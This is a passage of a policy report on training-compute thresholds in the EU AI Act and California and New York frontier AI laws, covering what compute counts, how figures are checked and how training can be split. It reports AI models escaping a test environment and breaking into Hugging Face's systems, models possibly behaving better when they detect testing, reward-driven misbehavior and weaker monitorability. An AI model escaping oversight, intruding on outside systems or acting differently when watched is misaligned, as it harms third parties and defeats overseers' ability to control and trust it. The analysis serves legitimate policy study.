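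OpenAI has not published these compute figures, and Epoch AI is only fairly confident that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the improvement also came from letting o1 use more compute for each answer. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed a similar improvement, and this comparison involves only one model. R1-Zero scored 10 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 training steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

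In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and never more than about 14 percent in the large models that they knew of, and partly because no scaling law covered it. This was sensible given the evidence at the time, but Epoch AI later found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 10 percent of pretraining compute would catch up in about five months. Its growth would then have to slow, because it would already be a large part of the cost.

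The usual count also leaves out some of the compute that makes a model better. Developers use other models to write training data, and for Microsoft's phi-4 this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. They also train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Other gains don't come from training. Claude Code, for example, makes Claude a much better programmer by giving it access to files, tools and databases.

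Epoch AI argues that if developers were only getting better at pretraining, lawmakers could keep up by updating the threshold from time to time. The problem is harder because the mix of methods keeps changing, and researchers don't know how much each method contributes or how the methods affect one another. For instance, reasoning training may do more for a strong pretrained model than for a weak one.

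Highway engineers can roughly convert different kinds of axles into standard single axles. AI researchers have no such conversion between pretraining operations and reinforcement learning operations. A regulator who adds the two together counts every operation equally, although the two kinds may have very different effects on the model.

The overall pace of progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration came around April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The timing alone can't prove that these methods caused the acceleration, but the GPT-4o and R1-Zero results suggest they played a large part.

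Epoch AI still sees much the same practical advantages in compute as Heim and Koessler do, and it expected the most capable models to keep coming from the largest training runs. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that last argument, though it may still hold if Mythos and Fable did take more than 10^26 FLOP.

### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler give several reasons to expect more capable models to be more dangerous. Many skills are useful for both good and bad purposes, so a model that can find security flaws for a company can also find them for an attacker. A more capable model will also have more users, who will rely on it for more important work, so its mistakes will do more harm. If a model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend, greater ability will help it achieve them.

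Experts who advised California in 2025 found some evidence that more capable AI models pose more risk. A California State Senate press release quotes them as finding growing evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological and other weapons. They also found growing evidence for concerns about loss of control, and noted that developers had reported large jumps in capability in these areas. Unlike the Road Test, which measured how much extra wear comes with a heavier axle, these findings don't show how much extra risk comes with a given gain in capability.

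Risk also depends on how well a developer protects its models, which training compute doesn't measure. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's threshold in 2025, but that US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

Training with more compute could even reduce one kind of risk. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what its developers intended, on four models that had gone through post-training in the same period. A lower score is better:

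| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behavior score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Larger and more capable pretrained models behaved better after post-training. Kaplan suggests stronger models learn the intended lesson from safety training more reliably. He is more worried about intensive reinforcement learning, because even one badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways nobody wanted. If he is right, two models with the same compute count could pose quite different risks, depending on how their developers divided the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

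Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary, and there are good reasons for caution. Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better for that reason. Stronger pretrained models can also be harder to supervise. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a monitoring program to check. And a capable model may do more harm than a weak one even if it misbehaves much less often.

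Axle-load limits have a similar gap, because the cost of the damage depends heavily on the road. Regulators can't tell from an axle's weight which road the truck will use, just as they can't tell from training compute how good a model's safeguards are or what people will ask it to do. But engineers can estimate a road's strength, while researchers are still working out how to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

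### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. The models had escaped from a testing environment, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the intrusion.

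This intrusion is close to the kind of event that frontier AI laws are supposed to address, but SB 53 did not cover it. The state said the intrusion did not meet the law's "reporting threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That phrase could refer to the compute threshold or to the amount of harm.

McCandlish argues that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, the proxy failed in an important case, because models below the threshold broke into another company's systems. But McCandlish works for Anthropic, a competitor that wants a lower threshold, and he acknowledges that the company doesn't know how much compute other developers use. The Carnegie Endowment's account suggests that OpenAI already had a model above 10^26 FLOP in 2025. However, outside estimates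 for Anthropic later turned out to be too high, and those for OpenAI could be wrong as well.

The law's definition of harm offers another explanation. SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarizes as incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An intrusion into one company's computers could easily fall short of both. If the duty to report depends on harm of that size, the incident would have been outside the law however much compute the models took to train.

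California's later proposals fit either explanation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after what it called dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The report's recommendations include wider reporting of safety incidents, which would address too narrow a definition of harm, and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would address too high a compute threshold.

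The cause therefore remains uncertain. A lower threshold might have brought the models under the law if they were below 10^26 FLOP, but it would have changed nothing if the harm was too small to count. The EU's experience suggests that the definition of a reportable incident matters in either case. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds important limits in the EU's reporting duty too, and warns that similar incidents could go unreported. The paper gives two other examples from 2026: a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

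## How the laws count training compute and who can check it

A law with a compute threshold has to define which computations count toward the total, because the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on what is included. Someone other than the developer also needs a way to check the total.

### The rules and their status

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the first compute threshold to take effect was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and size. President Trump revoked the order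 when he took office in January 2025.

The EU applies two training-compute thresholds under its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

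If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it is as capable as the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

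A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the best ones. It can't rebut it by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

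These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, the EU amended the Act in 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset) or other material modification. The law covers anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes a second category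 of "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a plan that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they will do about it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 had the same threshold as California's law, 10^26 operations, but a model also had to cost more than $100 million in compute. According to Willkie (2025), it also covered some distilled models if the compute cost more than $5 million. Amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed both the cost test and the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. A distilled model is now covered only if it passes 10^26 operations in its own right. The amendments also adopted California's revenue test for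 large developers.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways, such as giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's Department of Financial Services will also be able to write detailed rules, which could settle some questions the law leaves open.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups it with the other two states' laws, and all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes the Illinois law as inspired by SB 53.

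The table compares the rules whose thresholds appear above. The source for the New York and California penalties is Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | – |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
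| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### A limit and a trigger

Unlike an axle-load limit, which forbids heavier loads, a compute threshold only triggers duties, so a developer breaks these laws by neglecting those duties. The penalties therefore don't grow with the compute, whereas Georgia charges truck operators for each excess pound. Under the AI Act, a provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion that ignored its duties could be fined up to €300 million, whether it used 2 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model.

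A badly set compute threshold therefore does a different kind of harm from a badly set axle-load limit. Suppose a state set its tandem limit 10 percent too low, at 30,600 pounds instead of 34,000. A tractor-trailer with two full tandems would have to carry 6,800 pounds less. If it had been carrying 45,000 pounds of freight, its operator would need about 18 percent more trips every year to move the same goods. If the limit were too high, roads would wear out early. The highway agency would pay for the repairs, but it could see the damage accumulating and lower the limit.

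If a compute threshold is too low, developers have extra testing and paperwork, and the regulator has more models to examine. The regulator's extra work could be significant in the EU, where the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the regulator has to attend to every model above the threshold, it may give less attention to the most dangerous ones.

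If the threshold is too high, the regulator might hear of a dangerous model only after an incident. The EU can correct such a mistake for a single model by designating it. Under California's definition, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The state's remedy is slower: by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

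Even a well-placed compute threshold protects the public less directly than an axle-load limit, which reduces road damage by limiting the weight on each axle. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, but leaves much of the plan's content to the company. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law is partly a way to gather evidence for future policy. The EU Commission has stronger powers, including the power to order a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the market. In both places, how much protection the public gets depends on what the developer and the regulator do after a model crosses the threshold.

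### What counts as one model

A truck is clearly one vehicle, but a developer may keep training a model for years and release it under several names. In the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, and everything the same company later builds on that run is part of the same model, including updates after release and versions with different names.

This makes the EU's total cumulative. If a company releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then updates it every few months, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP each time, the total is 9.9 × 10^24 after three updates and 1.02 × 10^25 after the fourth. The company then has to notify the Commission, although the fourth update was no bigger than the others. For this reason, the guidelines tell providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

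The legal basis for counting updates made after release is somewhat uncertain. The Act's preamble describes the total as computation meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". The Commission's guidelines read the Act more broadly and count later updates too. That makes sense for models that developers keep improving, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

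The California and New York laws also add the compute used in later training to that of the original run. The amended text from the New York State Senate counts changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" and does not distinguish changes made before release from those made after.

### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions. The table applies the guidelines to a hypothetical model whose developer used a larger "teacher" model to generate private training data and discarded nine-tenths of the output.

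| Activity | FLOP | Included in EU total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the private training data | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes, including the discarded part |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Training the teacher model | 40 × 10^24 | No |

The three included items add up to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If the developer could leave out the compute used to generate the discarded data, the total would be 9.35 × 10^24, just below it. The Commission counts that compute because the developer had to generate all the data to find the best part. If the data were public, none of the compute used to generate it would count, since a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text.

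The EU total leaves out the teacher's training, which took nearly four times as much compute as everything the total includes. One argument for including it is that the new model learns from abilities the teacher acquired with that compute. But a company can use one teacher to train hundreds of small models. If the teacher's 4 × 10^25 FLOP counted toward each of them, all would be above the EU threshold, including some far too weak to pose a systemic risk. New York's original bill set a separate cost threshold for distilled models instead of adding the teacher's compute to theirs.

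Failed experiments are also hard to classify. The Commission excludes their compute because they improve the model only through what researchers learn. This keeps the total manageable, since a company would otherwise have to divide years of research among its models. But researchers use such experiments to find better methods, which have recently contributed more to capability than additional compute.

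Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test, which would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Generating a model's answers during its own reinforcement learning would count, but generating a standard data set that other developers could also use would not. The Commission asks whether the data is public, so it also counts the computation used to generate private data that could be reused.

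Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the regulator asked for it. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption. The exemption would save work, but the example of o1 suggests that training below that level can greatly improve a model.

Developers sometimes train two versions of a model separately and then merge them, for instance by averaging their parameters. The Commission adds the compute of both, so merging two versions trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues warn that merging doesn't improve a model in proportion to the added compute, and that counting all of that compute could discourage a useful technique.

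The state laws are much less detailed. Their definitions include compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but do not specify whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts. A developer close to 10^26 operations would have to interpret the law itself or wait for guidance.

The EU also lets a provider use any method of estimation if it believes that the true total is within 30 percent of its estimate. The invented model's true total is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, so an honest estimate could be as low as 8.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A 30 percent margin would be far too wide for axle weights, but 30 percent more compute makes little difference to a model's loss.

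### When another company modifies the model

Many companies start with someone else's model and train it further. Treating each of them as the provider of a new systemic-risk model would burden thousands of businesses that have made only small changes. The Commission's guidelines therefore suggest a one-third rule:

modifier becomes a provider if modification compute > original training compute / 3

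If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. A company that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for further training doesn't become a provider, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP does. Because the original was a systemic-risk model, the new provider takes on all the duties that apply to providers of such models.

The cutoff is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion extra tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 10 billion. A fixed cutoff would therefore be stricter for companies that modify large models. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have used a fixed cutoff of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, but the governor vetoed it.

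A modifier often won't know how much compute the original model took, because developers tend to keep the figure secret. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines replace it with the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. So if the original developer kept its figure secret, the company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP could become a provider, even though it made exactly the same change to the same model.

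The rule can also leave a model without a responsible provider at the higher level. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company uses 2 × 10^24 more to modify it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier used less than a third of the original amount, and the original developer isn't responsible for another company's independent changes. Neither company has passed a threshold, so the Commission would have to designate the model.

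The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. It expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, but the results of reasoning training suggest that much smaller amounts of compute can do so. The threshold is only indicative, however, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

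New York's definition seems to exempt more companies that modify another developer's model. It applies to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. On a natural reading, it would cover a company that fine-tunes such a model only if the company itself used more than 10^26 operations.

### Who can see the number

A police officer can check a truck's paperwork by weighing the truck, but a regulator can't check a developer's compute figure by measuring the finished model, because the model contains no record of how much compute went into it. Someone with a copy of the model can count its parameters, but the usual formula for compute also needs the number of training tokens, which only the developer knows for certain. Repeating the training to check would take about as much compute as the original run.

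The developer's own records are the best source for training compute because they show how many chips it used, for how long and how efficiently. A provider that notifies the Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the figure. The first estimate may be a forecast, since the guidelines tell developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins. Companies usually publish none of this, and Anthropic says outsiders have tended to overestimate its totals.

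Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on the hardware and one based on the model's size and data, so that a regulator can compare them. Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using 8,500 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations per second, and the developer says the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed.

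From the model: 6 × 1.5 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

From the hardware: 8,500 × 2,592,000 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is about 9.8 × 10^24. The Commission accepts either method, so the developer could report the lower figure if it considered that figure accurate. A regulator could ask for the logs behind the 40 percent figure, since at 50 percent the hardware estimate would be 1.1 × 10^25. Comparing the estimates can expose a careless mistake or a clumsy lie, but a determined developer could adjust the figures behind both until the estimates agreed.

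A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so regulators could check a developer's figures against its records. However, Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't clearly entitle regulators to those records, and cloud companies may resist sharing information about their clients. If a developer uses two cloud companies or owns some of its chips, each cloud company's records will also cover only part of the total.

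Cloud records are more useful for finding undeclared training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 had moved toward this by requiring the Commerce Department to propose rules for reporting foreign customers who trained large models on American cloud services.

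Regulators could also keep an inventory of large computing clusters and their owners. A cluster of 20,000 of the chips in the example, running at 40 percent of top speed, performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second. It could reach the EU threshold in about two weeks and California's in about five months. An inventory would therefore show who is able to train a model above each threshold, but not whether they had done so, because an owner might have used the cluster to answer customers' questions with existing models.

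Another check is to compare a model's test scores with its reported compute. If it does much better than other models with similar totals, the developer may have left some compute out or found a better method, and the comparison can't show which. Anthropic's recent models might have raised suspicion this way. Unexpectedly high scores are a reason to ask questions, but they're weak evidence of false reporting.

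Employees may be the most likely to notice a false report. Training a frontier model uses thousands of chips for weeks and involves engineers, managers and often a cloud supplier, so a company that misreported its compute would have to falsify many records and rely on many people to keep quiet. In this respect, a compute total is harder to fake than an axle weight, which a driver can change alone with a switch. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers at AI developers and cloud companies.

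For now, regulators rely mainly on what developers tell them. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 complained that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop the ability to verify compute claims (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission can already demand information, and Uuk reports that it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

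### What the chips could record

Chips could provide a record that depends less on the developer's honesty. AI chips already contain counters that measure how heavily the chip is being used, but the chip's owner controls the software that reads those counters. A manufacturer could build in a counter that the owner can't easily alter and have the chip sign each reading with a secret digital key, so that an inspector could detect a forged reading.

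Adding up the readings from all of a company's chips would give an upper limit on its training compute. If the chips had performed only 5 × 10^24 operations since the company began work on a model, the model couldn't have passed the EU threshold, as long as the company had no other chips and hadn't built on an earlier model. This would be a simple way to clear small developers.

For larger developers, the counter would measure the wrong total. A chip performs the same kinds of multiplication and addition whether it is training a model, testing one or answering a customer. In the invented example, the developer's chips performed 1.39 × 10^25 operations for the project, including the failed experiments and the reward model, but only 1.07 × 10^25 of these count under the EU guidelines. An inspector would need the developer's records of what each job was for to calculate the second figure from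 the first. Truck scales avoid this problem because the legal limit applies to everything resting on the axle.

The chips could also save occasional snapshots of the model's parameters during training. An inspector with the developer's code and data could start from one snapshot, repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the result matched the next snapshot. Repeating a thousandth of a 10^25 FLOP run would take the 20,000-chip cluster about 20 minutes. The match would be only approximate, because large training runs don't produce exactly the same numbers twice. The developer would also have to trust the inspector with code and data that would be valuable to competitors.

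Such a test could confirm that a declared run took place as described, but it couldn't reveal a run on chips the inspector didn't know about, or on the many existing chips that lack these features. Replacing those existing chips would take years, whereas a roadside scale can weigh a truck of any age.

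## Splitting or reconfiguring a training run

A developer can report its training compute accurately and still stay under a threshold by organizing the work differently. It can train a model in stages, split the work among several data centers or companies, transfer ability from an existing model, or train less and let the finished model compute for longer when it answers. Developers do all of these things for ordinary engineering reasons, so a law can't simply treat them as cheating. It has to count compute in a way that still reflects how capable the finished model is.

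### Four axles and four stages

An Interstate truck can legally put at most 20,000 pounds on one axle. An operator with 40,000 pounds to carry can comply by spreading the load over two axles at least 10 feet apart, or over four axles. Similarly, suppose a badly drafted law applies a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to each training run separately. A developer who wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP can stay under the threshold by training it in four stages of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP each.

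The table compares the two. The damage figures use the fourth-power law.

| Number of parts | Load on each axle (pounds) | Total road damage (ESALs) | Compute in each stage (FLOP) | Compute in finished model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 24.4 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |

Lawmakers want truck operators to spread a load over more axles, which reduces wear on the road. Dividing the training run has no similar benefit, because each stage starts from the parameters that the previous stage produced. The finished model is as capable as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training can make it.

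Four separate models, each trained from scratch with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would be weaker, each with a loss about 7 percent higher than one model trained with four times as much compute, by the scaling law described earlier. The staged model might also be slightly weaker, since developers choose a model's size to suit the compute they plan to use. But a developer who planned all four stages could choose the right size at the start.

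When the exponent in the formula for shared loads is 1, spreading a load makes no difference, and the compute from successive training stages adds up in the same way. The nearest equivalent on a highway is the main beam of a long bridge, which responds to the weight of the whole truck, so a limit on each axle isn't enough to protect it. A limit on each training run is inadequate for the same reason, and the law has to count all the compute that went into the finished model.

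Deciding what went into a model can be difficult. Suppose a developer trains four models separately and then uses them together, sending each question to whichever model handles it best. Erben and colleagues would not add up the four models' training compute, because such a group can rarely do anything that none of the models can do alone.

The answer is less clear if the developer builds the four into one new model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, mainly because this is practical. They admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute. Under the European Commission's rule for merged models, the total would be 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

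### What the current laws would count

The table sorts the possible changes by what the developer moves.

| Change | Included in EU count? | Included in California count? | Ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer trains in successive stages | Yes | Yes | Improving a model costs less than starting again |
| One developer uses several sites or cloud companies | Yes | Yes | One site may not have enough power or chips |
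| Several companies train the same model | Yes if they work together; otherwise it depends on the size of each change | Unclear | Companies build on models that others publish |
| A model learns from another model's outputs | Only the compute used to generate private data | Unclear for generating data; probably not for training the other model | Smaller models are cheaper to run |
| A finished model uses more inference | No | No | Hard questions need more work than easy ones |

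### Training in successive stages

Developers routinely train models in stages. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, but used much longer texts for about 5 percent of the training.

Earlier rules dealt poorly with this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a larger model from scratch would exceed the threshold, but giving the existing model a lot more general training might not, even if the result is just as capable. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether the later training counted toward the threshold.

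California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar gap. Pistillo and Villalobos read it as counting fine-tuning only if the original model had already passed 10^26 operations. The four-stage model would have started at 7.5 × 10^25, so the bill might never have covered it, even after its total reached 3 × 10^26.

The current laws handle this better. Under SB 53, the four-stage model passes 10^26 a third of the way through its second stage. It passes the EU threshold early in the first stage, and its provider would have to notify the Commission even earlier, because it would know from its training plans that the model would pass.

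Under California's wording, a developer might still claim that a small update isn't a material modification. Dozens of such updates could matter together, even if each one hardly would.

The EU also treats continuing with a model differently from starting a new one. A new large pretraining run starts a new count, even if the developer learned a great deal from the previous model. If the developer instead enlarges the old model and continues training it, the Commission includes the compute that went into the old parameters. This method works well for staged training, but ability can also pass between models without any parameters being copied.

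### Using several sites or cloud companies

In mid-2025 the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts of power, about as much as 80,000 households use. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Getting that much power in one place is hard, so some developers split a run across several data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5.

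In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to keep the copies in sync. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods can cut the communication by a factor of up to 500, so the sites can be far apart.

Neither the EU nor the California count depends on where the chips are. If a developer splits a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP across four buildings and reports only one building's share, it is misreporting the total. Distributed training therefore creates no gap in the definition, but it makes the total harder for anyone else to check.

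Suppose the developer divides the run equally among four cloud companies, so that each supplies 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a law required cloud companies to report any customer that used more than 10^26 FLOP, none of the four would have to report the developer. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" when it is done deliberately. In banking, structuring means breaking up a large cash deposit so that no single deposit is big enough for the bank to report.

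A rule based on the size of each computing cluster has the same weakness. Executive Order 14110 required a report at 10^20 operations per second. Two clusters of 6 × 10^19 operations per second would each have been below that threshold, although a developer might have been able to use both for one run.

Billing records could reveal a training run split across cloud companies only if someone combined the records from those companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the UK and the revoked US order all lacked an independent technical way to check whether a developer had spread its training across reporting boundaries.

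Even so, distributed training doesn't reduce the amount of compute a developer needs. Kryś and colleagues expect companies with vast numbers of chips to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any new method that works. Regulators are also likely to know already about any developer big enough to train a frontier model over several sites.

### Dividing the work among companies

When several companies develop a model together, the EU usually treats the project's coordinator as the provider, although in some cases the consortium itself can be the provider. Work that another company does on the provider's behalf counts toward the same total, so hiring three contractors to carry out three of the four stages would not lower it.

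The result is different if the companies act independently. Many do, because developers publish models for others to build on. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

Suppose the first company publishes a model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and three others improve it in turn, each using another 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table applies the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify a model.

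| Company | Compute in the model it starts with (FLOP) | Compute it adds (FLOP) | Share added | Becomes a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7.5 × 10^25 | – | Yes, as the original developer |
| Second | 7.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 100% | Yes |
| Third | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 50% | Yes |
| Fourth | 2.25 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 | One-third | No |

The fourth company finishes the most capable model of the series, but it has added exactly a third, and the test requires more than a third. A fifth company would add only a quarter. Because the test is relative, a change can more easily stay below the threshold as the model grows, although the Commission could still decide that a change was significant enough to make the company a provider.

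New York's law would probably cover none of the four companies, since it seems to count only the compute each company has used itself. California's total includes the original training run, but it is unclear whether it still does when a different company did that run.

The hardest case would be a model with no one in charge, because it would be unclear who had to notify the Commission. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised training" for projects in which many people contribute their own computers and no central organization coordinates the work. By mid-2025 no project had fully achieved this, though several startups were working toward it.

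For now, such projects are small. By mid-2025, two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, and these models performed worse than others of that size. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, while the largest training set in the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion.

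### Learning from another model

Distillation passes ability from a "teacher" model to a smaller "student" model without copying parameters. Its main attraction is that the student is cheaper to run. It can also reduce the compute needed for training. In experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models performed as well as ordinary ones trained with two and a half times as much compute.

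Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens of private training data for a student with 10 billion parameters. Producing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six:

Generating the data: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the student: 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

The EU count for the student model is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from generating text with the teacher model. This is about a fifth of the threshold, because the count excludes the teacher's training.

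The calculation is harder if the teacher belongs to another company. The student's developer knows how many tokens it bought, but it probably doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, so it can't work out the larger figure. Erben and colleagues note the same problem for any count that includes compute on hardware the developer can't access.

Distillation therefore weakens the link between a model's count and its capability more than staged or distributed training does. The teacher's developer may well have duties under both laws, but these don't automatically extend to the student. The EU could still designate a highly capable student, but California couldn't. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need further legislation.

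### Moving effort from training to inference

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and picks the best. This makes sense commercially because developers have to pay for training in advance but need extra inference only when a question is difficult.

Legal counts of training compute leave out inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the EU thresholds, those in the revoked US order, and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none attached any duty to inference. California's count also covers only training.

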